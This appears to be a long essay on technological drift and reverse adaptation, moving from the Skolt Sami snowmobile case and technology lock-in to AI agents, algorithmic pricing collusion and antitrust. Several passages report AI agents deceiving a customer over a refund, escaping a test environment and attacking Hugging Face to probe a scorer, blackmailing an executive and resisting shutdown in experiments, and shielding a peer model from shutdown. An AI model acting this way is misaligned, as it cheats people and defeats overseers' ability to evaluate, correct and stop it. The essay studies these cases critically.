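By 2026 some agents had the opposite fault. In a simulation by Andon Labs that February, Claude Opus 4.6 started with $500 and was told to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance after a year. It averaged about $8,000, far more than earlier models. In one run, it promised a customer a refund and then decided to keep the money. Its instructions contained nothing about honesty. In April Andon Labs gave another agent, Luna, a real shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the staff, but Andon Labs remained their legal employer and guaranteed their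 pay.

The first shop's aim did change. When customers asked for discounts, it put pleasing them ahead of profit, which nobody had planned. That preference came from how Anthropic had trained the model, so the character of the means did influence the end. But Anthropic's own end stayed the same. It kept judging the shop by its profits, saw that it was losing money and changed the system. It would have been reverse adaptation if Anthropic had responded to the losses by deciding that the shop's real purpose was to please the staff.

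### The Hugging Face incident

Claudius never tried to find out how Anthropic was judging it, but in July 2026 a much larger group of agents tried to learn how an evaluator was scoring them. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

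METR concluded that the attack seemed to be motivated mainly by a wish to understand how the test's scorer worked, and less by a wish to steal the answers. The scorer is the program that decides whether an attempt has succeeded, and OpenAI was using its results as a proxy for what the models could do. An agent that learns how the scorer works can look for ways to raise its score that have nothing to do with the ability being tested. A high score may then mislead the company about what its model can do.

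The agents' motive is uncertain. Investigators can read what the agents wrote while they worked, but a model's written reasoning may leave out some of what influenced its actions. The agents had also been assigned to break into systems as part of a hacking test, and a bookkeeping agent might behave differently.

The incident is nevertheless the clearest real case of AI agents pursuing a measure at the expense of its purpose. OpenAI did not ask the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they needed no help from employees. But OpenAI did not change the test's purpose to suit them. It treated the attack as a serious failure, contained the agents, and later paused part of its training for two weeks. If it had used the scores to decide that the models were ready for release, the agents' aim would have begun to replace OpenAI's.

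### Do models favor their own continued operation?

Several of Winner's patterns depend on managers who want their organization to survive. An AI system might also try to keep itself running, even without any fear of death, because it usually cannot finish its task if it is switched off. Researchers have tested whether AI systems do this, mostly in invented situations.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email account. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of trials, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to prevent the replacement. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive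 in 55 percent of trials when it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in only about 7 percent when it wrote that it was probably being tested. Anthropic knew of no such case in ordinary use when it published the results.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit, used a simpler setting, in which it gave models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that the computer would soon shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 trials, and still did so in 7 of 100 when it was instructed to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the experiment with instructions that clearly gave the shutdown priority over the math problems, and the interference stopped. They concluded that the model had been trying to complete its task under confusing orders. Palisade later found that clearer instructions greatly reduced the interference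 but did not eliminate it in every model.

The results of *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study by Yujin Potter and colleagues, are harder to explain in this way. Models in its scenarios sometimes acted to prevent another model from being shut down, although nobody had asked them to and their task didn't require it. They may have been imitating loyalty between colleagues, which is common in the human writing they learned from. The scenarios also described the two models' past dealings with each other, information an office system would seldom have.

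None of these experiments tests whether an agent steadily favors more AI in budget reports. That behavior matters most for an institution because it might go unnoticed, unlike a refusal to be switched off. Researchers could ask an agent to choose between suppliers for an office, with the agent's own service as one of the options, and vary the prices until it switched. They would then repeat the test with other models to see whether the saving had to be larger for each model to replace itself than to replace a rival.

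### Which of the five patterns have AI systems carried out?

The promotion of needs has the best evidence. In the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model learned to talk users out of their trips without being instructed to. This is a direct example of a system changing what its users want, although the users were simulated.

The evidence on influence over regulators also comes mostly from artificial settings. A model that blackmails the executive who is about to replace it is trying to control its overseer, but this happened only in a fictional company. In the Hugging Face attack, which was real, the agents were trying to understand the scorer that judged them. This is a step toward influencing an overseer, much as an oil company has to learn how a regulator works before it can lobby effectively.

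To control its market, an AI system would have to keep competitors from taking its supplies or customers. Claudius bargained with suppliers and set the shop's prices, but customers talked it into discounts so easily that it had little control over what they paid. More capable agents have done better in simulated markets, but no agent appears to have gained lasting control of a real one.

There is no good example of an AI system that finished its task and looked for another in order to keep running. The shutdown experiments interrupt a model in the middle of its work, whereas the polio foundation had completed its work. Most agents stop when they finish, but an agent with an open-ended instruction, such as making a profit, never finishes.

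Agents have raised false alarms, but not to gain resources. In an early version of Andon's simulation in 2025, a model tried to close its business, noticed that it was still paying a $2 daily fee, and tried to report this to the FBI as a crime. It was confused and had nothing to gain. An agent would be discovering a crisis in Winner's sense if it reported a threat or shortage because similar reports had brought it a larger budget or more authority. Training could reward this behavior if managers regularly gave a forecasting system more to do after alarming forecasts, but this is conjecture for now.

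### Is it only a matter of specifying the objective?

An engineer could object that all these cases involve badly specified objectives, which people can correct. NaviHealth's managers could delete the 1 percent target and reward accurate assessments. Andon Labs could add honesty to its instructions. Anthropic did correct Claudius, and the DeepMind researchers stopped o3's interference by rewriting a few sentences. On this view, talk of changed purposes makes an ordinary engineering fault sound mysterious.

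The objection is right about many of the examples, but it assumes that somebody can still recognize the fault. Anthropic could because it wanted a profit and could check a bank balance that Claudius had no power to redefine. The fault was harder to recognize in the Hugging Face case. The break-in at Hugging Face took place from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face, which had no interest in the test's scores, disclosed it on July 16, but OpenAI, which was running the test, did not establish until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible.

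If staff keep stays within 1 percent of nH Predict's prediction, comparing predicted with actual stays will make the program appear almost perfectly accurate in total, whatever the patients needed. In the example with cutoffs, a manager who looked only at the records would see the gap between predicted and actual stays shrink with every update. To notice the fault, someone has to judge recovery by another standard, such as whether patients can climb their own stairs or whether they soon return to the hospital.

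These people need not work for the insurer. Nursing homes, families and appeal judges still applied Medicare's original standard, which is why so many refusals failed on appeal. Such people can therefore help specify a better objective, as long as they have the information and power to insist on it. In June 2024, however, patients and their doctors appealed only 18 percent of the refusals that the HHS OIG counted, so the other 82 percent produced no second opinion that anyone could use to correct the system.

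## How do consequences build up that nobody chose?

A court can order UnitedHealth to explain a target that its managers set, but technological drift is harder to litigate because it combines the effects of many choices that people made for unrelated reasons. On pages 85 and 86 of *Autonomous Technology*, Winner imagines a badly built supertanker that breaks up and spreads oil over the beaches. The shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis decided to build a fleet of supertankers, and engineers chose their design, but the disaster also depends on decades of technical and social change. Winner doubts that it makes sense to say "we" chose all this, since "we do not remember having been consulted."

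Winner takes this view of change partly from Marx, who wrote that the division of labor in early factories took shape "behind the backs of actors". As Winner reads him, Marx allows that people could choose freely but finds they seldom get the chance. A few people pick among designs, everyone else adapts, and the adaptations accumulate. Winner suggests "drift" as a better name for this than "determinism" because he sees innovations moving in several directions at once toward uncertain destinations, rather than history following a law (p. 88).

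### The snowmobile in Sevettijärvi

Winner's fullest example concerns the Skolt Sami, a reindeer-herding people whom older books call Skolt Lapps. Finland lost their home territory to the Soviet Union in the Second World War, and one group settled around Sevettijärvi, in the country's far north. The anthropologist Pertti Pelto lived there in 1958 and 1959 and returned several times after the first snowmobiles arrived, so he could describe the same community before and after it adopted them in *The Snowmobile Revolution* (1973).

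In the 1950s the Skolts ate reindeer meat, made clothes and shoes from the hides, and traveled by reindeer sled. (Winner writes that snowmobiles replaced dogsleds, but *Technological change and its impact in Arctic regions* (Müller-Wille and Pelto, 1971) describes reindeer sleds.) Herders stayed close to their reindeer in winter, which kept the animals fairly tame. Families owned herds of similar size. Children received reindeer as gifts, including one for their first tooth, so a new couple already had the beginnings of a herd.

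In late 1961 a Finnish schoolteacher bought a Canadian snowmobile, which he used for fishing trips and hauling wood. Herders in Sevettijärvi bought two machines the next winter, then three, five, eight and sixteen in the winters that followed. By 1971 nearly all of the 72 households had one. The snowmobile was attractive because it cut a round trip to the shops in Norway from three days by sled to five hours.

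The machines also let herders gather the reindeer in one fast roundup, so they stopped staying with the herd through the winter. The animals became half wild, and the noise and smell of the engines frightened them. Fewer calves were born, possibly because pregnant females had to run so hard during the roundups. Families also slaughtered reindeer to pay for the machines, which cost about $1,000 each and another $425 a year in fuel and repairs.

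According to Pelto, the average household owned 52 reindeer before the snowmobile and 12 in 1971. About two-thirds of households had given up herding, and one family owned a third of all the reindeer in the community. If the average covers all 72 households, that family had nearly 290 animals and the remaining herders had at most about 25 each. Winner writes that an egalitarian society became a hierarchical one almost overnight. He says the Skolts in one sense knew exactly what they were doing when they bought a faster way to herd, but in another "they never knew what hit them" (p. 87).

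Each purchase also affected the next. As more herders used machines, the reindeer grew wilder and harder for anyone to manage on skis. Müller-Wille and Pelto, who mainly studied the neighboring parish of Utsjoki, found that the first owners' advantage forced the other herders to buy a machine or give up herding. Helander-Renvall, in *Logical Adaptation to Modern Technology*, adds that herders faced enormous social pressure to buy. A herder who wished that nobody had a snowmobile could still have a good reason to get one.

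### How much of this did the snowmobile cause?

Much else changed between 1958 and 1971, so comparing those two years cannot isolate the snowmobile's own effect. Tim Ingold, a British anthropologist who did fieldwork in Sevettijärvi between 1971 and 1974, gave a different explanation in *The Skolt Lapps Today* (1976) and accused Pelto of "an anecdotal and irresponsible use of data". Ingold emphasizes a shift from intensive herding, in which owners stay near their animals, to extensive herding, in which they rarely see them. In *On reindeer and men* (2009), the prologue to a later book, he recalls arriving to find the herds scattered and out of sight.

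According to Ingold, severe overgrazing and a series of disastrous winters had scattered and depleted the reindeer herds, and herders tried to round up the remaining animals with snowmobiles. They missed many calves, which went unmarked, so nobody could tell whose they were. The local herding association auctioned these calves the following year, and a handful of younger men who had led the way with snowmobiles bought them. A family's herd could therefore shrink even if its reindeer had as many calves as before. In *A Changing Culture*, a review of Ingold's book, Whitaker explains that owners had so little contact with their animals that they had to hunt for one when they needed it. Ingold called this "predatory pastoralism".

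Some of the evidence for his explanation comes from Pelto's own work. Müller-Wille and Pelto report that several hundred reindeer starved to death in Utsjoki in the spring of 1968, after an unusually hard winter. They also judge that snowmobiles had made herding there more efficient, with more roundups and more sales, although only the herders who could afford a machine gained much. Utsjoki is mostly open country, while Sevettijärvi is rocky and forested, so snowmobiles suited Utsjoki better. A similar district without snowmobiles would help measure their effect, but herders across the region bought them so quickly that few such districts can have remained.

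Ingold's explanation fits Winner's idea of drift better than Pelto's does. Winner describes drift as the result of several interacting changes. Ingold points to poor pasture, bad winters, auctions and a new machine, while Pelto blames the machine alone for ruining a community.

Later events in Sevettijärvi look less like drift, and calling them drift would obscure that the state chose the outcome. In *Changing Work Patterns of the Skolt Sámi*, Itkonen (2018) found that all of the Skolts there took part in herding in 1951, but only 25 percent did in 2002. He blames the decline partly on mechanization and partly on government policy. After Finland joined the European Union in 1995, it began to subsidize larger herds and gave nothing to owners of fewer than 80 reindeer, who made up 18 of the 41 herding households in 2002. The state wanted fewer people to own the reindeer, and it kept the policy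 even though 85 percent of Sevettijärvi's herders objected. In *Skolt Sami and Industrialization*, Itkonen likewise says that the state promoted the industrialization of herding since 1995.

### Why politics comes too late

The herders knew they were objecting to subsidies, but Winner thinks that people harmed by drift usually don't know what to object to. He uses this to criticize pluralism, a theory of American politics that goes back to James Madison. Pluralists hold that people recognize their interests, form groups to defend them, and bargain with other groups over scarce resources.

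On pages 89 and 90, Winner argues that drift breaks this process at the start. The combined effects of several technologies reach people who took no part in the decisions. They cannot organize until they know something threatens them, and by then the change may be irreversible. They can still ask for compensation or a larger share of the benefits, but they can't prevent the harm. Winner calls this kind of politics "barndoor closure", as in closing the barn door after the horses have left.

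The Skolts fit this argument well. In 1963 nobody could have formed an association of families who would lose their herds to the snowmobile, because nobody knew which families those would be. Pelto noted that the community never had a chance to discuss the machine's likely effects and decide whether to accept it. By the early 1970s most families depended on payments from the Finnish government, the sort of compensation Winner expected.

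But people sometimes organize in time to limit the harm. Nobody intended to thin the ozone layer when manufacturers began putting chlorofluorocarbons into refrigerators and spray cans. Two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned of the danger in 1974. Governments agreed to limit the chemicals in 1987 and later phased them out, and the ozone layer has begun to recover. It helped that only a few companies made the chemicals and that they could sell substitutes, whereas the Skolts had no substitute for a tame herd.

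Political scientists had proposed a remedy called technology assessment, in which researchers study a technology's likely effects and inform the people who stand to lose. Winner doubted that more data would be enough, because he thought society had a reason for not wanting to know.

### Unintended but "not not intended"

Winner writes on page 97 that unintended consequences are "not not intended", meaning that the original plan seldom includes anything to prevent them. For example, a city that allows noisy construction machines without setting a limit does not intend the noise, but it isn't trying to keep the streets quiet either.

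Winner also argues that inventors often have little idea what their inventions will do. Valdemar Poulsen could not foresee the many uses of his magnetic recorder, and Philo Farnsworth had only a limited sense of what television would mean. People have learned from such cases that technology does more than anyone planned, and they count on this because many of the surprises are welcome. Winner concludes that every plan contains a concealed "unintention", a hope for unplanned benefits together with a willingness to put up with unplanned harm (p. 98). Müller-Wille and Pelto report that the snowmobile brought some of these benefits, as Sami from different areas met more often and began to feel greater solidarity. Winner observes that discussions of unintended consequences usually leave out such benefits because nobody needs to fix them.

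This explains why Winner calls drift a "voluntary determinism" (p. 99). A society chooses not to ask about the results too early, and then has to live with results it did not choose. If someone had insisted on knowing what the computer would do to civilized life before anyone built one, people would have thought them an enemy of progress. Winner also complains that children had watched television for almost thirty years before social scientists seriously asked how it affected them. He exaggerates, because the psychologist Hilde Himmelweit and her colleagues published a large British study, *Television and the Child*, in 1958.

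Societies sometimes insist on learning about a technology's effects before it spreads. Since 1938, American law has required drug companies to show that a new drug is safe before they sell it. Some people also accept the risk of unforeseen effects less voluntarily than others. An engineer who hopes for pleasant surprises may have accepted the risk of unpleasant ones, but an elderly herder who never wanted a snowmobile had not.

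### How an early lead becomes permanent

People might still turn back once they see the results. The technological imperative is one reason they often don't, since so much else has been built around the device. The economist W. Brian Arthur described another reason in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, people arrive one at a time in random order and choose between two technologies, A and B. Suppose half gain 10 from A and 8 from B, and the other half gain the reverse. Each earlier adopter of a technology also adds 1 to its value, perhaps because more shops then repair it.

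At first, everyone chooses the technology they prefer. But if A gets ahead, its lead starts to outweigh the preference for B. The table shows how much more A is worth than B to each kind of person.

| A's lead in adopters | To people who prefer A | To people who prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 1 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |

When A leads by two, people who prefer B gain equally from both, and we can assume they choose B. Once A leads by three, everyone chooses A, which increases its lead, so nobody chooses B again. If B leads by three, the same happens in reverse.

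Until one technology leads by three people, each new person is equally likely to choose A or B. There is a one in four chance that the first three people all prefer the same technology and settle the contest. Settling it takes nine people on average, and there is only about a 6 percent chance that it is still open after 21. Nobody could have predicted the winner from people's tastes, because these are evenly divided.

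In this version the two technologies are equally good overall, so it doesn't much matter which one wins. Now suppose each adopter of B adds 2 to its value instead of 1. If the first three people all prefer A, which happens one time in eight, A still wins for good, because the next person who prefers B would get 11 from A but only 10 from B. By the hundredth person, A is worth 107 or 109, depending on their taste. If everyone had chosen B from the start, it would now be worth 206 or 208. Every person made the best choice available at the time, and nobody can gain by switching alone.

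The snowmobile gained its advantage over skis in a similar way. Each new machine made the reindeer wilder, which lowered the value of skis. In the model, this has the same effect as raising the value of snowmobiles, because only the difference matters. The lock-in was not complete, though. Müller-Wille and Pelto describe roundups in which men on skis or on foot guided the reindeer into the corral at the end, because snowmobiles frightened the animals.

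#### Does this happen in practice?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that people often get stuck with a technology that is clearly worse. The usual example was the QWERTY keyboard, which was said to have survived only because typists had already learned it, even though the Dvorak layout was faster. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they pointed out that much of the evidence for Dvorak came from a wartime U.S. Navy study, in which the layout's inventor, August Dvorak, seems to have been involved. A more careful government study in 1956 found no benefit in retraining typists to use Dvorak.

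They also argued that if people would gain a lot from switching, someone can profit by getting them to switch. In the example where B improves faster, B's owner could pay the first person a little over 2 to choose it. If the second person still preferred A, a tiny payment would be enough, and the third would choose B without being paid. Spending little more than 2 would prevent a loss that grows with each new adopter and reaches about 100 for the hundredth.

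This objection is serious when a company owns the better technology, knows early that it is better and has the money to promote it. It has less force in Sevettijärvi, because nobody owned the old way of herding, so nobody could have profited from paying young herders to keep using skis.

### Control and momentum

The payment also has to come early, when it is hardest to know whether it is needed. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new but cannot yet foresee its harmful effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma. He recommended choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply if they turn out badly, instead of trying to forecast better. People do sometimes learn enough while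 there is still time to act, as the ozone agreement shows.

The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied the growth of electricity networks, used the term "technological momentum" for the later stage. He held that a technical system is easier for society to shape when it is young, and does more to shape society once it is large and established. Part of this momentum comes from the money companies have invested in equipment, and part from people's commitment to the system. According to a post on the blog Cyborgology, this commitment is psychological as well as practical, and the people who build a system may feel it even more than those who use it.

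One of Hughes's examples is the German chemical company BASF, which learned before the First World War to make ammonia under high pressure. Demand fell after the war, and the company was left with expensive equipment and engineers who had a rare skill. It used them to make methanol and then, as part of the larger company IG Farben, gasoline from coal. This gasoline cost more than ordinary gasoline, so in 1933 IG Farben signed a contract in which the Nazi government guaranteed it a price. The engineers who first worked on ammonia had not intended to supply such a government with fuel.

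Momentum pushes technological drift in a particular direction, though the drift can still be stopped. For example, American car companies had the factories and experience to build large cars, but when oil prices rose in the 1970s, many of their customers wanted smaller ones.

### Do social groups decide what a technology becomes?

Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, two sociologists of technology, thought that accounts like Winner's treat the technology as given. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), they used the history of the bicycle to argue that social groups decide what a technology becomes. Young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s because riding it took skill and nerve, while many women and older people found it unsafe. These groups saw different problems in the same machine and favored different solutions. The air-filled tire was first meant to reduce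 vibration. Racing cyclists did not mind the vibration, but they adopted the tire when it proved faster. Designs stopped changing so much only when the main groups considered their problems solved.

Helander-Renvall takes a similar approach to the snowmobile. She uses actor-network theory, which treats people and objects as parts of one network and rejects the idea that technology changes society from outside. On her account, Sami herders made the snowmobile into a herding tool by experimenting with it, combining it with skis and relying on their detailed knowledge of snow and terrain. In early 1963 a neighboring district hired herders with snowmobiles from Utsjoki and was so impressed that its own herders bought some. In *The Steel Dog in the Canadian Arctic*, Hoshang also questions whether the rapid change from dog teams to snowmobiles amounted to a loss of culture.

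Winner replied to the constructivists in *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993). He objected that they explain where technologies come from but pay little attention to how those technologies then affect people's lives and communities. He also asked who decides which groups are relevant, since a researcher who studies the groups that argued over a design may overlook people who had no say in it. He criticized the constructivists, too, for refusing to judge whether the results were good or bad.

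Helander-Renvall's evidence supports both sides. Wealthy and influential herders led the experiments, and many younger men were eager to follow. But herders who resisted found it harder and harder to go on using skis, and some had neither the money nor the skills to keep up with the change. These herders belonged to the community that adopted the snowmobile but had little influence over how it did so. Constructivists can explain how the machine came to suit the leading herders, but they would also have to trace what happened to the poorer families after 1963 to answer Winner.

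Most scholars now take the constructivist view, according to Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), while politicians and computer scientists still tend to speak of AI as a force acting on society from outside. The essay quotes a later remark by Winner that most people outside the academic field believe they must "scramble to catch up" with developments beyond deliberation. That belief could worsen drift even if it is false, because people who think a change is inevitable have little reason to organize against it.

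### Competition and the direction of change

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that constructivists and determinists can both be right, at different scales. Someone who studies a few groups arguing over a bicycle will see plenty of choice, but choice matters less across many societies and long periods, because military and economic competition limits which technologies survive. A society with weaker weapons or less productive industry than its rivals must catch up or risk losing wealth, territory or independence. Dafoe calls this mechanism "military-economic adaptationism".

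Japan may be an example. For more than two centuries, its shoguns tightly controlled foreign trade and gun-making. American steam warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades a new government had built railroads, factories and a modern navy. Many Japanese people took part in these decisions, but a government that rejected all foreign technology would have struggled to keep the country independent.

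Dafoe's argument also describes a process comparable to natural selection, which Elster thought social explanations lacked. This process makes drift less random than in Arthur's model, where the order in which people choose decides which of two equally good technologies wins. A technology that lets its users conquer or outsell everybody else can win even if it starts with fewer users, and nobody has to want or foresee the society that results.

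The same process may have been at work on a small scale in Sevettijärvi. Herders with snowmobiles could buy the unmarked calves that other families had lost, so mechanized herding spread partly through the losses of those who did without it. But by Pelto's figures, the community ended up with far fewer reindeer than before. Competition had favored the method that gave its users an advantage over their neighbors, even though the community as a whole did worse. Researchers who warn of gradual disempowerment by AI worry that the same could happen there.

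This kind of selection is weaker where rivals are few or a state protects its industries, and rivals can sometimes agree to reduce the pressure. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting defenses against ballistic missiles, because each feared it would have to build more missiles to overcome the other's defenses. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

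## Can outcomes that nobody chose build up among AI systems?

The herders of Sevettijärvi decided to buy each snowmobile, though nobody chose the combined result. When software sets prices, people no longer need to make the individual decisions either. In April 2011 two booksellers on Amazon were offering *The Making of a Fly*, a biology textbook. One seller's program priced its copy at 0.9983 times the other's price, just low enough to undercut it. The other seller's program priced its copy at 1.270589 times the first seller's price. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27 percent, and at that rate 55 rounds would take a $50 book past $23 million. The biologist Michael Eisen, who followed the listing, saw the price peak at $23,698,655.93.

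Neither seller wanted that price, and one of them soon corrected it. Those programs followed fixed rules, but programs that learn from experience can settle on prices that are merely high. Customers may not notice such prices, and owners have no reason to correct them.

### How programs can learn to charge high prices

Suppose two gas stations face each other across a road, and each chooses a high or a low price every day. The table shows one station's daily profit.

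| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Station charges high | 10 | 3 |
| Station charges low | 13 | 6 |

A station earns 3 more that day by charging the low price, whatever its rival does. Two stations that each maximize that day's earnings will therefore both charge the low price and earn 6 each, which economists call the competitive outcome. If both charged the high price, they would earn 10 each at the drivers' expense, but owners who agreed to do this would be running an illegal cartel.

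Two stations can keep prices high without an agreement if they care enough about future profit. Suppose each station charges the high price if yesterday's two prices matched and the low price if they differed. A station that undercuts its rival earns 13 today, but tomorrow both charge the low price and earn 6 each, and then both return to the high price. The station that undercuts earns 19 over the two days, compared with 20 if it had kept its price high. Undercutting is therefore less profitable if a station values tomorrow's profit at more than 75 percent of today's.

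A program can find such a strategy by trial and error. In Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, the program keeps a table with a row for each situation, here yesterday's two prices, and a column for each price it can charge. Each cell holds an estimate of the total future profit from charging that price in that situation. After each day the program adjusts the cell it has just used:

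new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (today's profit + δ × best estimate for tomorrow's situation)

The learning rate α sets how far one day's experience moves the estimate, and δ is the discount factor. Let α be 0.1 and δ be 0.9, and suppose the rival already follows the matching rule. Charging high every day is then worth 100. If the program overestimates the value of undercutting at 110, it will undercut. It then earns 13 and ends up in a situation worth 96, so the new estimate is 0.9 × 110 + 0.1 × (13 + 0.9 × 96), or about 108.9. Further attempts move the estimate toward 99.4, and the program stops undercutting once the estimate drops below 100. It does this without any concept of an agreement or a competitor, since the rival's price is just part of the situation.

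In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let two such programs learn against each other. Each could charge 15 prices and remembered only the last period, so its table had 3,375 cells. The programs' profits ended up 70 to 90 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. If one program cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and both then gradually returned to the old level.

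The high prices depended on this punishment. When the researchers had the programs give much less weight to future profits, the gain in profit fell from over 80 percent to 16 percent. The gain was also small when the programs had no memory of past prices. In about half the runs at one typical setting, neither program could have earned more if it alone had changed its strategy.

Pricing algorithms can also keep prices high without threatening punishment. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) studied a seller whose algorithm earns, over time, about as much as the best single price would have. They proved that prices can stay well above the competitive level even if the other seller's algorithm never reacts to its rival's prices. A regulator could therefore remove every threat from the code and still not get competitive prices.

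### Would this happen outside a simulation?

Calvano and colleagues' programs needed 850,000 periods to settle in a typical setting, which would take 97 years if prices changed every hour. Learning is slow partly because the programs begin by choosing prices at random. As *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) explains, a program can't learn to cooperate with a rival that prices at random, because the rival never punishes it. High prices can emerge only after both programs have mostly stopped experimenting.

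Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel raise a further objection in *Artificial Collusion*. The simulated firms start at the same moment with the same algorithm, settings and list of prices, and they keep using that algorithm even though another pricing rule would earn more. The researchers think real firms could hardly synchronize so closely without an explicit agreement. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) also finds little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices, and it cites experiments in which enough random experimentation made the effect disappear.

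Other critics, including Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, say that the programs charge high prices because they stop exploring too soon. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that prices can then lock in, much as an early lead does in Arthur's model of competing technologies. This criticism matters to economists who want to reserve the word "collusion" for a strategy of rewards and punishments, but it matters less for drift, because customers pay the same whether the programs have learned to punish each other or failed to find a better price.

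### German gas stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to gas stations in 2017. Stations there must report their prices publicly, so both researchers and rival software can follow them closely. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses this data to compare stations before and after they appeared to adopt the software.

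Nobody published a list of adopters, so the researchers had to infer which stations they were. They looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two of these four measures came within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017. Two of the researchers summarize the work in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023).

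Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't, for example by having better managers. To reduce this problem, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign that its headquarters was encouraging adoption, and measured the effect of that encouragement. They estimated that adoption raised margins, the difference between price and cost, by about 15 percent.

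A station with no local competitor gained nothing from adoption, as it might have if margins had risen because of better demand forecasts rather than weaker competition. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted. The increase was then almost 40 percent compared with similar markets where none had adopted. Adopters in these markets also became quicker to match a rival's price cut, but no quicker to match an increase.

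This pattern is hard to explain unless the software weakened competition. But the method can't rule out that a brand's headquarters changed its pricing policy in other ways at the same time, and the researchers had no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by any brand or software firm. They also couldn't see whether neighboring stations used the same product. If the stations did, the supplier may have coordinated their prices, deliberately or not, which would make this a weaker example of separate systems producing a result together.

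According to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, the effect took a couple of years to develop, about as long as human sellers have taken to coordinate. Programs like those in the simulations would need far longer, but commercial software also trains on past sales before it sets its first price.

### Language models that set prices

A language model needs no separate training to set prices, because the text it was trained on already includes a good deal about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents each set a price in each of 300 periods. The researchers told each agent to maximize long-run profit and showed it recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. They did not mention cooperation or say that the competitor was a computer.

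Prices rose above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions tested. They were lower under the version which stated that a lower price usually sells more. Under the other version, which repeated that profit was the goal, the agents' combined profit came close to a monopolist's. Three hundred hourly price changes take less than two weeks, so the objection about a century of learning does not apply. The researchers later found similar results with GPT-5.2.

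Fish and colleagues also tested whether the agents' written reasoning affected their prices. They rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and ran it forward again. The agent then charged substantially more.

Two copies of the same model with the same instructions can coordinate relatively easily. Keppo, Li and colleagues varied the sellers in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), mostly using the open model DeepSeek-R1. The table shows how far prices rose above the competitive level.

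| Sellers | Price increase |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| Three patient language models | 36% |
| Four patient language models | 11% |
| Five patient language models | 3% |
| One patient and one short-sighted language model | 10% |
| Two language models, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |

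Prices stayed high when the models differed in size, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. They mostly did not stay high when goals, data or methods differed. The risk of high prices may therefore be small in markets with five or more varied sellers and greater in a town with two gas stations.

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested a harsher market where the goods are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. Most ordinary learning algorithms settled near the competitive price, although some needed millions of periods. Language-model agents that set a new price every period, after seeing the full list of past prices, could keep prices high. Agents that set a pricing plan only every 25 periods, from a summary of past results, moved toward the competitive price when they faced one another. The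 researchers conclude that an inspector would have to examine how a company has set up its agent, as well as the model and its instructions. The company's staff choose many of the conditions that produce the prices, though not the prices themselves.

### What the law can reach

Under antitrust law in most countries, the test is whether competitors made an agreement. Clark and Ershov concluded in 2023 that a company adopting pricing software on its own would not violate most such laws, even if the software learned to keep prices high.

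American enforcement has concentrated on RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords. The Justice Department sued the company in August 2024, alleging that the software used these landlords' confidential data and aligned their rents. RealPage settled in November 2025 without admitting liability. According to Mondaq's *2025 Antitrust Round-Up*, the company agreed to accept a court-appointed monitor and to stop selling software that uses competitors' confidential data less than a year old. Dixon (2026) reports in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* that a judge approved the deal in May 2026. A federal court also approved a settlement with tenants in November 2026, according to Strupp (2026) in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*.

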